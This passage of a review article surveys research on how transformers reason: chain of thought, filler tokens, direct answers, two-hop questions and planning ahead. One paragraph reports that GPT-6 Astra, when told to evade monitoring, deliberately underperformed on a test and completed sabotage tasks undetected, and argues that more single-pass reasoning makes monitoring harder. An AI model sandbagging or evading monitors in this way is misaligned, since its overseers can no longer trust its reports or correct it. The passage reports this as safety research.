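Intermediate results also have to fit into tokens. A result that is one of 120 permutations fits easily, but a search through a network must record every place it has visited, which can take many tokens. In the arithmetic chains of Feng and colleagues, each line performs one operation and copies the rest of the expression, so the total length grows roughly with the square of the number of operations. To avoid this bottleneck, some researchers have proposed "continuous thoughts", which feed a vector back into the model instead of a token.

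Finally, the model has to learn which steps to write. He and colleagues trained some models to skip steps, such as by writing only every second or every fourth running result. These models stayed at chance, and only those that wrote every result succeeded. A lack of layers is unlikely to be the reason, at least when few steps were missing, because four-layer models could track about 30 permutations in a single pass if training gave them the correct result at every position. The models probably had enough layers to combine a few permutations but did not learn to do so without seeing the steps in between.

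Large models can also fail to write steps that would help them. When Tomlinson and colleagues switched off GPT-5.2's hidden reasoning and told it to count 1s one at a time, it often refused or gave a wrong total without counting step by step. A model that chooses the right steps can still make a mistake partway through a long chain.

### One long chain or many short ones

Developers can use extra computation to generate one long chain of reasoning, or to generate many short ones and take the most common answer. Short chains need less computation per token and can run at the same time. However, they do not build on one another, so running more of them adds parallel computation without allowing more sequential steps.

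In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) compared one long chain of thought with a majority vote over many short ones. In their test problem, a model has to decide which of two endpoints is connected to a starting point in a network with two separate parts. They proved that one chain of polynomial length can solve this problem, while a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does barely better than chance. The result assumes that TC0 does not contain all of L, and the proof is then short because a shallow circuit can run all the short chains in parallel and count the votes.

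The argument for an exponential gap uses a simpler model of reasoning, in which each step reveals the neighbours of one point already found. Each part of the network is a row of d junctions, with a short route of l links and a long route of 2l links between each junction and the next. Nothing at a junction shows which route is shorter, so the choice is a guess.

For d = 400 and l = 5, the shortest path has 2,000 links. Their formulas give a 4,800-step search a success rate of at least 99.97 per cent. A 2,400-step search, though still longer than the shortest path, succeeds at most 50.0006 per cent of the time. To be right two-thirds of the time, a majority vote would need roughly a billion of these shorter searches.

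The exponential result applies to the simplified search, and a real transformer may be able to follow several links in one pass. Still, a small transformer trained on the task and an open 32-billion-parameter reasoning model both showed the same pattern in experiments. At some chain lengths, they needed many more parallel attempts to make up for a slightly shorter chain. When Mirtaheri and colleagues trained models on the task with reinforcement learning, the chains gradually became longer.

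The advantage depends on the problem. If a short chain already has a reasonable chance of success, making several attempts and taking a vote among their answers may be a better use of the same computation.

### Filler tokens

Some extra tokens carry no intermediate results. A row of dots between the question and the answer gives the model more positions, each with its own vector in every layer. But the dots are the same whatever the model computes, so they can't pass a result from the last layer back to the first. Filler tokens like these therefore add parallel computation but not serial depth. The same is true of pause tokens, which are special blank tokens that developers train a model to use before it answers.

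Filler tokens can still help when the work can be done in parallel. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a four-layer model to decide whether a list contains three items that add up to zero, where each item is a short row of digits and the sums ignore carries. With filler dots, the model reached 100 per cent accuracy on a version of the task that it could not solve without them. Each dot could, for example, add up one pair of items in one layer and look for a matching third item in the next. A list of 12 items has 66 pairs, and none of their sums depends on another.

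The model learned to use the dots only when its training included worked examples that split the problem into independent parts. Examples in which later steps depended on earlier ones did not help. Pfau and colleagues noted that two commercial models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler on ordinary questions and mathematics.

More recent models can benefit from filler text. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave models 907 mostly easy competition problems and made them answer immediately. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 45 per cent right. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 between the problem and the answer raised this to 51 per cent. Dots, meaningless Latin text and stating the problem five times worked about as well. With a chain of thought, the same model solved about 91 per cent, so filler provided only a small part of the benefit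 of written reasoning.

On generated arithmetic problems the gain was larger, from 47 to 59 per cent. Greenblatt did not establish whether filler helps with anything besides arithmetic. Filler also does not help every model. Gemini 3 Pro's score on the arithmetic problems fell from 53 to 32 per cent with filler, though it rose to 68 per cent when the prompt repeated the problem.

On strongly serial problems, filler has not helped. He and colleagues described the permutation task in words to Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, as a series of rotations of an object. The 32-billion-parameter model got 62 per cent of four-step problems right with its full chain. With filler in place of the chain, no model scored above 3 per cent at any length. Even with its full chain, the 32-billion-parameter model got only 29 per cent of eight-step problems right.

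They also let reasoning models finish their chains on harder mathematics, then replaced the text with filler before the models answered. The filler lowered the largest model's accuracy by 82 percentage points on AIME 2024, a difficult school competition. Shuffling the sentences of the chain made almost no difference. By that stage the chain usually contains the answer, and the model only has to find it in the last pass.

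### How much of the objection survives

A model that can write at length is not limited to a constant number of computational steps, contrary to LeCun's 2023 premise. With a polynomial number of tokens, a suitable transformer can solve any problem in P, including planning in a Markov decision process. It cannot solve problems outside P with that many tokens, but neither can any ordinary program that runs in polynomial time.

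A fixed limit on output length also limits how many sequential steps a model can compute, but this limit is far looser than the one set by the number of layers alone. Any computer with a time limit has the same kind of practical constraint. The objection that fixed computation per token limits multi-step reasoning applies fully only when the model has to answer directly or when the tokens it writes carry no useful results.

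LeCun's later complaint that chain of thought is inefficient and limited is harder to dismiss. The theorems show that good chains exist, but experiments are needed to determine how reliably a trained model writes them and how much computation that takes.

Training cannot remove the limit on a single pass, so a model still has to write something down when a problem needs more depth than its layers provide. This matters for safety, but as He and colleagues point out, the theorems don't require the chain to be readable or to accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

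## How much can models work out when they must answer at once?

To measure what a model can do without a chain of thought, researchers tell it to answer immediately and usually limit the length of its reply. An answer of several tokens still takes several forward passes, but a tight limit leaves little room to write intermediate results. Comparing the model's scores with and without written reasoning gives an estimate of how much the written steps help.

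### Early tests with arithmetic

In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Bubeck's team at Microsoft Research found that GPT-4 was far more accurate at arithmetic when it wrote out the steps than when it answered at once. According to Kurtulush's *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), Cobbe and colleagues had seen the same effect in a much smaller model in 2021. They trained a 6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take two to eight steps. It solved 20.6 per cent of them when it wrote out its working, but only 5.2 per cent when it gave just the final answer.

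Multiplication became a standard example after Dziri, Lu and colleagues tested models on numbers of up to five digits in *Faith and Fate* (2023). GPT-4 got 59 per cent of the products of two three-digit numbers right, and ChatGPT got 55 per cent. Accuracy fell to almost zero as the numbers got longer.

The researchers broke each problem down into the steps of multiplication as taught in school. To multiply 7 by 49, for example, you work out 7 × 9 = 63, write down the 3 and carry the 6, work out 7 × 4 = 28, add the 6 to get 34, and put the 34 in front of the 3 to get 343. Longer numbers need more steps, and the longest chain of steps in which each needs the result of the one before also grows.

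Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems with answers but no working. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, including three digits by three, but failed on larger ones. GPT-4's 59 per cent is therefore not the limit of what the architecture can do. Multiplication is also in TC0, so in principle a transformer does not need more layers as the numbers get longer. GPT-3 also failed on larger problems when trained on written-out steps, so a lack of serial depth cannot fully explain the failure.

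Some of the models' partial successes came from shortcuts. The last digit of 347 × 286 has to be 2, because 7 × 6 = 42, and a model can learn this rule without learning to multiply. Dziri and colleagues confirmed that models had learned such patterns. They also found that when a model answered correctly, its training data was more likely to contain the same intermediate calculations. When models multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, 82.3 per cent of their correct answers followed written working with at least one error, which suggests that the models had often remembered the answer.

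*Faith and Fate* also argues that errors accumulate over long calculations. If each of 100 steps has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, and any error ruins the answer, the calculation succeeds about 37 per cent of the time. The argument assumes that the model rarely recovers from a mistake. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that reasoning models now learn during training to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. The argument therefore applies less well to them.

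Later small models remain poor at arithmetic when they answer directly. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports results for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 tasks. On multistep arithmetic, their direct answers were right 0 and 2 per cent of the time respectively, compared with 66 and 89 per cent with a chain of thought. Larger models can do much better. In Greenblatt's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 answered almost half of a different set of arithmetic problems correctly without any extra tokens.

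### Accuracy and the number of steps

In a study from August 2026, Kurtulush examined whether direct answers get worse as problems need more steps. The study covered three open models and five common benchmarks, with 800 questions from each benchmark except HumanEval, which has only 164. For most benchmarks, direct answers were limited to 32 tokens and answers with a chain of thought to 2,048. The table shows the percentage correct without and then with a chain of thought.

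| Benchmark | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

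The chain of thought added 54 to 68 percentage points on the two mathematics benchmarks and less than five on the two that mainly test knowledge.

On GSM8K, the largest model got 54 per cent of one-step problems right when it answered directly, and about the same share of problems with two or three steps. Its accuracy fell to 18 per cent on problems with four to six steps and 7 per cent on those with seven or more, though the last group had only 14 problems. With a chain of thought, accuracy was between 91 and 98 per cent in every group. On MATH, direct accuracy similarly fell from 46 per cent on the shortest problems to 15 per cent on the longest, while accuracy with a chain of thought stayed above 82 per cent.

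A model could also score well on direct answers by remembering answers from a well-known benchmark. To check this, Kurtulush repeated the test on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems but keeps their structure. The largest model's direct score fell from 39.9 to 30.4 per cent, so memory may have helped it somewhat. The other two models' scores changed by less than four points. All three models still gained about 60 to 65 points from a chain of thought, so memorised answers cannot explain the benefit of writing out the reasoning.

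These results are consistent with models running out of serial depth, but they do not prove it. Problems with more steps also have more numbers to track and more chances for error, and some steps can run in parallel. Kurtulush acknowledges that chain of thought adds total computation as well as a place to write intermediate results, and the study cannot separate the two effects.

The number of layers seems unlikely to be the only cause. Qwen 2.5 32B has 64 layers, while the small models that Merrill and Sabharwal trained on permutations needed only about 13 layers for a list of 64 permutations. Reading a word problem and doing the arithmetic may take several layers per step, but the permutation models were also trained far more on their one task than a general model is on solving word problems without writing out the steps.

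The study uses complexity theory loosely. It labels GSM8K and MATH "P-complete", but a fixed set of short problems has no complexity class. Its hypotheses came from the theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu, but Kurtulush accepts that the theorem does not apply to prompts of realistic length.

### Where written steps do not help

Kurtulush had also predicted that a chain of thought might lower accuracy on questions that need little sequential computation. On MMLU and ARC-Challenge, accuracy instead stayed the same or rose by up to 4.6 points. Kurtulush cites a larger review by Sprague and colleagues (2025), which found that chains of thought help mainly with mathematics and symbolic reasoning. In that review, 95 per cent of the total gain on MMLU came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's response.

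The only clear loss was on HumanEval, where Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 74.4 to 45.7 per cent. Kurtulush has no explanation for it. The "direct" condition gave models up to 256 tokens to write a program, so the comparison was between writing code immediately and explaining the solution first. The 32-billion-parameter model gained 23 points from explaining first.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* reports a few more cases where writing out steps lowered accuracy. Across the 25 tasks, written steps raised average accuracy by 23 points for Llama and 25 for Qwen. But both models did worse with them at choosing a film similar to a given list and at picking the funniest alteration of a name, neither of which involves an obvious calculation with intermediate results to write down. Qwen also did worse at judging what caused an event.

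The same tests included Boolean expressions, a type of problem outside TC0 if TC0 and NC1 are different. When answering directly, Llama got 58 per cent right and Qwen 72 per cent, while guessing would give about 50. Chains of thought raised these scores to 84 and 95 per cent. The theorem does not predict these errors, because it concerns expressions of unlimited length.

### Two-hop questions

The simplest test of sequential reasoning is a two-hop question, which requires combining two facts linked by an entity that the question does not name. For example, to answer "When was Barack Obama's wife born?", a model can first work out that his wife is Michelle Obama, then recall that she was born in 1964. Researchers call the linking entity, here Michelle Obama, the bridge entity.

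When a question has two steps, such as identifying a person and then finding a date associated with them, a model using a chain of thought can write the name first and then look up the date. To answer directly, it has to find the name and use it within the same forward pass. Models often answer both single questions correctly but fail on the combined one. Press and colleagues named this problem the compositionality gap in 2023.

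A model with dozens of layers should have enough of them for two lookups, but the first lookup may finish too late for the second. Suppose a model is asked when Barack Obama's wife was born. If it stores birth years in layers 10 to 30 but doesn't work out who his wife is until layer 40, it can't look up her birth year, because the computation has already passed the layers that store it.

In 2024, Biran and colleagues found evidence that models identify the bridge entity first and work out the second fact only in later layers, according to *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026). When a model failed, Biran and colleagues took a vector from a later layer, put it back into an earlier layer, and let the model continue from there. This recovered the correct answer for up to 66 per cent of the failed questions. At least in those cases, the model therefore had the necessary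 knowledge and could use it when given another run through some of its layers.

Correct answers are harder to interpret. Many web pages mention the Obamas together, so a model might associate "Barack Obama's wife" with 1964, her birth year, without identifying her. It might also answer "What currency is used in the country whose capital is Paris?" by associating Paris with the euro. A model that relies on such shortcuts can do well on questions about famous people and places but fail when the two facts never appear together.

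### Why knowing both facts is not enough

To rule out such shortcuts, researchers train small models from scratch on invented facts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, created 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts connecting them, then trained an eight-layer transformer on all of the facts. The training data also included 273,600 two-hop examples, but these used only 95 per cent of the facts. The model saw the remaining 5 per cent only as single facts. It then had to answer new two-hop questions:

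| First fact | Second fact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Appeared in two-hop examples | Appeared in two-hop examples | Perfect |
| Appeared only on its own | Appeared in two-hop examples | Clear improvement late in training |
| Appeared in two-hop examples | Appeared only on its own | Near chance |
| Appeared only on its own | Appeared only on its own | Near chance |

The model had learned every fact, so only the type of practice differed. It could use an unpractised fact for the first step but not for the second.

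To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues checked which word each layer's vector would produce if the model stopped there. The bridge entity was clear by layer 5. The probability of the final answer began to rise after that layer, so the upper layers were doing the second lookup.

Which layers need to learn a fact depends on the question. If the question is when Michelle Obama was born, the lower layers can retrieve the date and the upper layers only have to turn it into an output word, so the upper layers never need to learn the fact. In a two-hop question, however, the lower layers must first find her name, which leaves the upper layers to retrieve the date. They can do this only for facts that they had to retrieve in the two-hop training examples.

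Two further experiments support this account. For single facts, a linear formula predicted the final vector almost perfectly from the one at layer 5, which suggests that the upper layers did little more than convert it. The formula worked much less well for two-hop questions. Zhang and colleagues also trained the upper layers further on the unpractised facts, presented as internal vectors, without adding any two-hop examples. This greatly improved accuracy on the two failing combinations.

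Eight layers were enough for two lookups, since the model made no errors when both facts had appeared in two-hop examples. It failed on other questions because of where training had stored the second fact. This also suggests why writing out the intermediate name helps even with such a short calculation. Once written, the name enters the next pass at the first layer, so the model can use the lookup that already works for the single fact.

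Venuto and Venuto closed the gap in a similar model by changing only the training data. In a two-hop question, the second relation comes one position later than the relation in a single fact. They added an extra copy of each fact with a placeholder token that moved the relation to that later position. The model then learned to answer two-hop questions about facts it had never seen in a two-hop example. Without the extra copies, its accuracy on these questions stayed near zero.

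This worked only when all parts of the training were present. The model failed if the additional copies covered only the unpractised facts, apparently because nothing connected the new format to the two-hop examples it had learned from. It failed on every kind of two-hop question if the training contained no two-hop examples. Ordinary text has no such fixed positions, so developers could not apply the same fix directly to a large model. But the result shows that a standard transformer can learn to combine facts it has only seen separately.

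### The effect of pretraining data

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, ran a similar test in ordinary English. They invented 100,000 people, each with a friend, an enemy and details such as a birthday, home city and university. They trained models on short biographies of everyone. For one group, the training text also included statements that combined two facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend. The other group appeared only in the separate biographies.

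A small GPT-2 model correctly answered 97 per cent of single-fact questions about the second group, but only about 1 per cent of two-hop questions. A model six times as large did no better. Karmim and colleagues tried nine ways of adding combined statements and other structured data about the first group. The best raised two-hop accuracy to 76 per cent for people in that group whom the model had not been asked about during its later question-answering training. Two-hop accuracy for the second group never rose above 2 per cent.

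The wording of the statements mattered. Suppose Zinedine's closest friend is Thierry. With only statements that named Thierry as the link, two-hop accuracy stayed at 2 per cent. Statements that gave the friend's birthday without naming him raised it to 54 per cent. These statements match the two-hop question more closely, but they also let the model connect Zinedine directly with the date. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations about particular people, not a general way of combining facts. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at 1 or 2 per cent throughout.

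They also conclude that a model must see facts combined during pretraining before it can combine them in a direct answer. That is too strong as a general rule, because Venuto and Venuto's model combined facts it had seen only separately, and Zhang and colleagues' model could do so when the unpractised fact came first. A safer conclusion is that ordinary single-fact training does not reliably teach this skill, even when the facts are repeated in more natural wording.

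### When both facts are in the prompt

A model does not need to have memorised the facts if the prompt provides them. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this with models of up to 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens of filtered web text. Each prompt stated the birth years of three people, then said that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three. The model had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. The facts and the question together took seven short sentences. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3 per cent of the time.

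No model reliably beat chance across the tests. The smaller transformers, with 1.3 and 3 billion parameters, scored within five points of chance. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50 per cent, but lost most of their advantage over chance when 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text separated the statements. Changing the wording, the answer format or the type of fact did not help.

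The same models could find a single birth year in a prompt almost perfectly, even with the 500 extra tokens, so they had trouble following the link from one person to another, not reading the prompt. The largest models had 32 layers, which should be ample for two lookups. Allen-Zhu attributes the failure to training, arguing that a network may be able to represent a computation that it never learns in training.

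This evidence goes against a view that Karmim and colleagues take from earlier work, that models have trouble combining memorised facts but not facts in the prompt. But it covers only models at the end of pretraining, before any training on instructions or reasoning. A trillion tokens is also fairly little by current standards, as Meta used about 15 times as many for Llama 3.1 8B. Allen-Zhu recommends adding simple two-hop examples early in pretraining because the skill may be hard to teach afterwards.

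### Direct answers from frontier models

Ordinary benchmark scores are weak evidence of what the strongest models can do in a direct answer, because these models normally write a chain of thought first. Karmim and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 that found the compositionality gap in the Claude, Gemini and Mistral models of the time, but those models are much less capable than today's best models.

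In the more recent tests by Greenblatt and by Tomlinson and colleagues, models did fairly well on some tasks and very poorly on others. Without written steps, Claude Opus 4.5 solved nearly half of a set of mostly easy competition problems, while GPT-5.2's accuracy on simple problems such as counting fell to chance as the inputs grew. A competition problem may need few sequential steps if the model recognises the type of problem, whereas an exact count depends on every item. These results predate GPT-6 Astra and the other leading models of late 2026, so they do not show how much those models can work out in one pass.

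How much a model can work out without writing down its reasoning also affects how well people can monitor it. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had more control than its predecessor over what it wrote in its chain of thought. When researchers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI saw no sign that the model was hiding reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and took this to mean that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that require little reasoning. If so, the risk will grow as models can do more in a single pass, because they will need to write down fewer of the steps that monitors look for.

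## Do models look ahead before they write?

A standard model chooses one token at the end of each forward pass and cannot change it afterward. This doesn't rule out choosing a token with regard to what comes later, though critics often conclude that it does. People also speak one word at a time, often already knowing how the sentence will end.

A perfect next-token predictor would have to take later tokens into account. In the LessWrong discussion *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, one of the researchers behind an Anthropic study gives the example of the question "What do you call someone who studies the stars?" If nine in ten people would answer "an astronomer" and one in ten "a stargazer", the correct probability for "an" as the first word is 90 per cent. The natural way to get this right is to work out the likely noun first.

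Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, make the same point with the chain rule of probability. For a text of three tokens, the rule is:

P(r₁, r₂, r₃) = P(r₁) × P(r₂ given r₁) × P(r₃ given r₁ and r₂)

Next-token probabilities can therefore describe any way of writing, including that of a novelist who decides on the ending first. But the rule shows only that the right probabilities exist, and a model may not learn them in training.

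### Why next-token training can reward preparation

Training compares the model's prediction at every position with the actual next token, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the total error, known as the loss. Because later positions can use the results of computation at earlier ones, a change to the computation at position 10 may improve the prediction at position 15. Training then favours that change, even if it doesn't improve the prediction at position 10.

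Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, describe two ways useful information can reach later positions. In "pre-caching", the model computes something for a later token even though it doesn't help predict the next one. With "breadcrumbs", what helps predict the next token also happens to help later. To tell these apart, they trained "myopic" models, in which errors at later positions could not affect what the model learned to compute at earlier ones. This removes the incentive for pre-caching but still allows breadcrumbs.

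The first experiment used an artificial task in which each position receives a random number x. The correct output is usually x itself, but with probability p it is the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous numbers. A small transformer has trouble computing ten sines at once, but it can easily compute one at each position and store it. When p is 1 per cent, a stored sine has about a 90 per cent chance of never being used. The normally trained model computed the sines anyway and had an error of 0.096. The myopic model's error was 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 it would get by always answering zero.

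Pre-caching mattered much less for ordinary text. A small GPT-2 model had a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use any earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33, so pre-caching accounted for only about 6 per cent of the benefit of context. In a second family of models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between normal and myopic training grew with model size.

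*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also supports the breadcrumbs explanation, in which the features a model computes to predict the next token happen to help with later ones. In Google's Gemma 2, the features that training developed to help with later tokens were less useful for predicting up to five tokens ahead than the features it developed for the next token. Finding information about future words inside a model is therefore weak evidence of planning.

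### The path-star task

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a puzzle to show how next-token training can fail to teach a model to look ahead. A path-star graph has a starting point with several separate paths leading away from it, such as these two:

```
      3 → 9 → 2 → 5
    ↗
  7
    ↘
      8 → 1 → 6 → 4
```

The model gets the links in random order, followed by the start and the goal:

1→6, 7→3, 2→5, 8→1, 7→8, 9→2, 6→4, 3→9; start 7, goal 4

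The model has to write the path 7, 8, 1, 6, 4. Its only decision is whether to go from 7 to 3 or to 8. Working backwards from 4 makes this easy, because only one link leads into each point. The link into 4 comes from 6, the link into 6 from 1, and the link into 1 from 8. However, the model has to work this out before it writes the 8.

In standard training, called "teacher forcing", the model always receives the correct previous tokens, even if it would have written different ones. When it predicts the 1, it already has "7, 8" and only needs to find the link that starts with 8. It can then find the 6 by looking for the link that starts with 1. This lookup works for every point after the 8 and requires no planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues.

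Once a model has learned the shortcut, only the first choice can train it to search. Finding the 8 takes three backward lookups, and the result is no better than a guess until all three are right. If the model had to discover each lookup among ten possible operations, only one of 1,000 combinations would work. With nine lookups, there would be a billion combinations.

They trained each model on 200,000 graphs of the same shape but with different numbers, then tested it on new graphs of that shape. The table gives the percentage of paths that GPT-2 Large, a 36-layer model, got completely right. Path lengths include the starting point.

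| Graph | Guessing | Standard training | Correct previous tokens hidden | Path written backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 5 points | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 5 paths of 5 points | 20 | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 paths of 5 points | 10 | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 paths of 5 points | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 2 paths of 20 points | 50 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

With standard training, the model did no better than guessing. A smaller transformer and Mamba, a recurrent model without attention, failed in the same way. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, even if it led away from the goal. But on the graph with 20 paths, they had trouble learning even the shortcut.

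The "teacherless" version replaced the correct previous tokens with identical placeholders, so the model had to work out every point from the graph alone. GPT-2 Large learned to predict the later points before it learned to predict the earlier ones. The two smaller models, which had not been pretrained on text, failed on almost every graph, so the method was less reliable than the table may suggest.

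Writing the path backwards was much easier because each step then needs only one lookup. This suggests that the model could solve the original problem with a chain of thought, by writing the path from goal to start and then copying it out in reverse.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspected, but did not test, that the same problem affects storytelling. Suppose a friend betrays the hero in chapter two and turns out to be a double agent in chapter five. During training, a model predicting chapter five already has the betrayal in its input, so it could learn to explain such events afterwards without learning to plan them.

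In a later FAQ about the paper, Nagarajan accepts that current language models can solve the puzzle, and that reinforcement learning or a chain of thought would help. He also agrees that the failure is so complete only because the puzzle's paths, unlike language, never branch. He is still concerned that next-token training may waste data and computation, even where models eventually learn to plan.

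### Why the task is hard to learn

A follow-up study, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025), showed that small standard transformers can learn the task after minor changes to their training. Frydenlund trained eight-layer models on 100 million examples each. With ordinary training, they failed even on nine-point graphs. Some succeeded when Frydenlund hid part of the correct path during training or replaced some of its points with random ones.

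Hiding points may help because it blocks the shortcut, but Frydenlund argues that this is only part of the explanation, since some other changes work without blocking it. In this account, the model mainly needs practice on smaller parts of the search. In the example above, if the 8 and the 1 are hidden, the model has to find the 6 by taking one step back from the goal. If only the 8 is hidden, it has to find the 1 by taking two steps back. Finding the 8 takes three. In ordinary training, no points are hidden, so the model can use the shortcut to find the 1 and the 6 and only gets practice on the hardest search, the one for the 8.

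Frydenlund concludes that the task does not reveal a basic flaw in next-token training. The results support this, but the models succeeded less often as the graphs grew, so Nagarajan's concern about efficiency still stands.

*Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) describes another remedy, which is to have standard transformers predict the list of links as well as the path. They then reached perfect accuracy, but this took a large amount of data. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports success with training a model to predict several future tokens at once.

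### A rhyme chosen in advance

The path-star models learned a single artificial task. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined how a deployed language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, writes rhymes. Given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have written most of the line before choosing a rhyme, or it could have chosen "rabbit" first and written the line to lead to it.

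To find out, the researchers trained a second network to imitate parts of the model. Its units are called features, and many of them correspond to a recognisable concept. The researchers then traced which features had led to the word "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

A network can carry information that has no effect on its output, so the researchers tested whether the model used these features by changing them inside the original model and letting it continue writing. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to write a line ending in "habit" instead. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) give the resulting line as "His hunger was a powerful habit" in *What's the plan?*.

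The researchers could also make the model end a line with a word that did not rhyme. After a first line ending in "gentle light", adding the feature for "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". They added the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended the line with that word 70 per cent of the time.

These interventions show that the model's internal state at the line break can determine the last word and shape the words before it. In the original couplet, the "rabbit" features helped to produce the word "like", which set up the comparison. Lindsey and colleagues also found that inserting the "green" feature into the carrot couplet had an effect only when they did it at the line break. If the feature simply made "green" more likely wherever it was active, inserting it later should have worked as well.

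The experiments do not show how often the model plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, either the model had no plan or their method failed to detect it. They estimate that the method gives satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They present their examples as proof that such mechanisms exist, not that they are typical.

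### How far ahead do models plan?

Several studies in 2026 looked for similar plans in open models. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for internal planning. First, something inside the model must represent a later word and cause the model to write it. Second, that representation must lead the model to choose earlier words that prepare for the later one. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model might already represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas". This would not meet the second condition, because the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was.

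In the simplest test, models completed sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer, "an accountant", requires the model to choose "an" before it writes the noun. Among the Qwen3 models, the two smallest always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that called for it. Suppressing the features for the planned noun made correct uses of "an" less likely, and strengthening them helped models that had chosen the wrong article.

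Looking ahead to the end of a line was much harder. Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line of a couplet, and the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, but they led to the new rhyme no better than the original words did. The models usually began the second line with little planning, then looked back for the rhyme sound near the end.

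Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion after testing 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They computed the average difference between a model's internal vectors for lines with one rhyme and for lines with another, then added it at a single token near the end of the first line. In most models, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed correctly.

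They also checked whether the middle of the second line set up the rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. Every model chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance. This test can detect a slight bias towards the rhyme, whereas Hanna and Ameisen looked for a clear advantage over a line written for a different rhyme.

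Most of the models in Maar and colleagues' study responded strongly only to changes at the last word of the first line. That word already contains the sound to be matched, so a model can refer back to it without choosing a rhyme in advance.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested this more directly in models with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the coming rhyme from the vectors at the line break. This worked in the largest model of each of the three families they studied. They then replaced the vector at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma 3 27B switched to the new rhyme 63 per cent of the time at the best layer, though that figure comes from five pairs of prompts and has a margin of error of about 15 points. The replacement had almost no effect in the other models, including Llama 3.1 70B,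 where the probes had predicted the rhyme.

In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes could predict nearby tokens, but eight tokens ahead they did no better than guessing from word frequency. How far ahead a model carries information seems to depend on what it has learned to do. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on sequences from an artificial grammar carried information mainly about the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths carried information about much later ones.

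The evidence for short-range planning is good, but in open models it is patchy even over a single line of verse. Those models are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, which may plan further ahead, since planning increased with model size in several of these studies.

### Limits from depth and from training

The path-star failures come from training. GPT-2 Large had 36 layers both when it failed and when it succeeded, and Frydenlund's models needed only eight. In theory, the number of layers needed to trace a path grows only with the logarithm of its length, as it does for graph connectivity. So LeCun's point about a fixed number of steps does not explain why a model would fail to look four points ahead.

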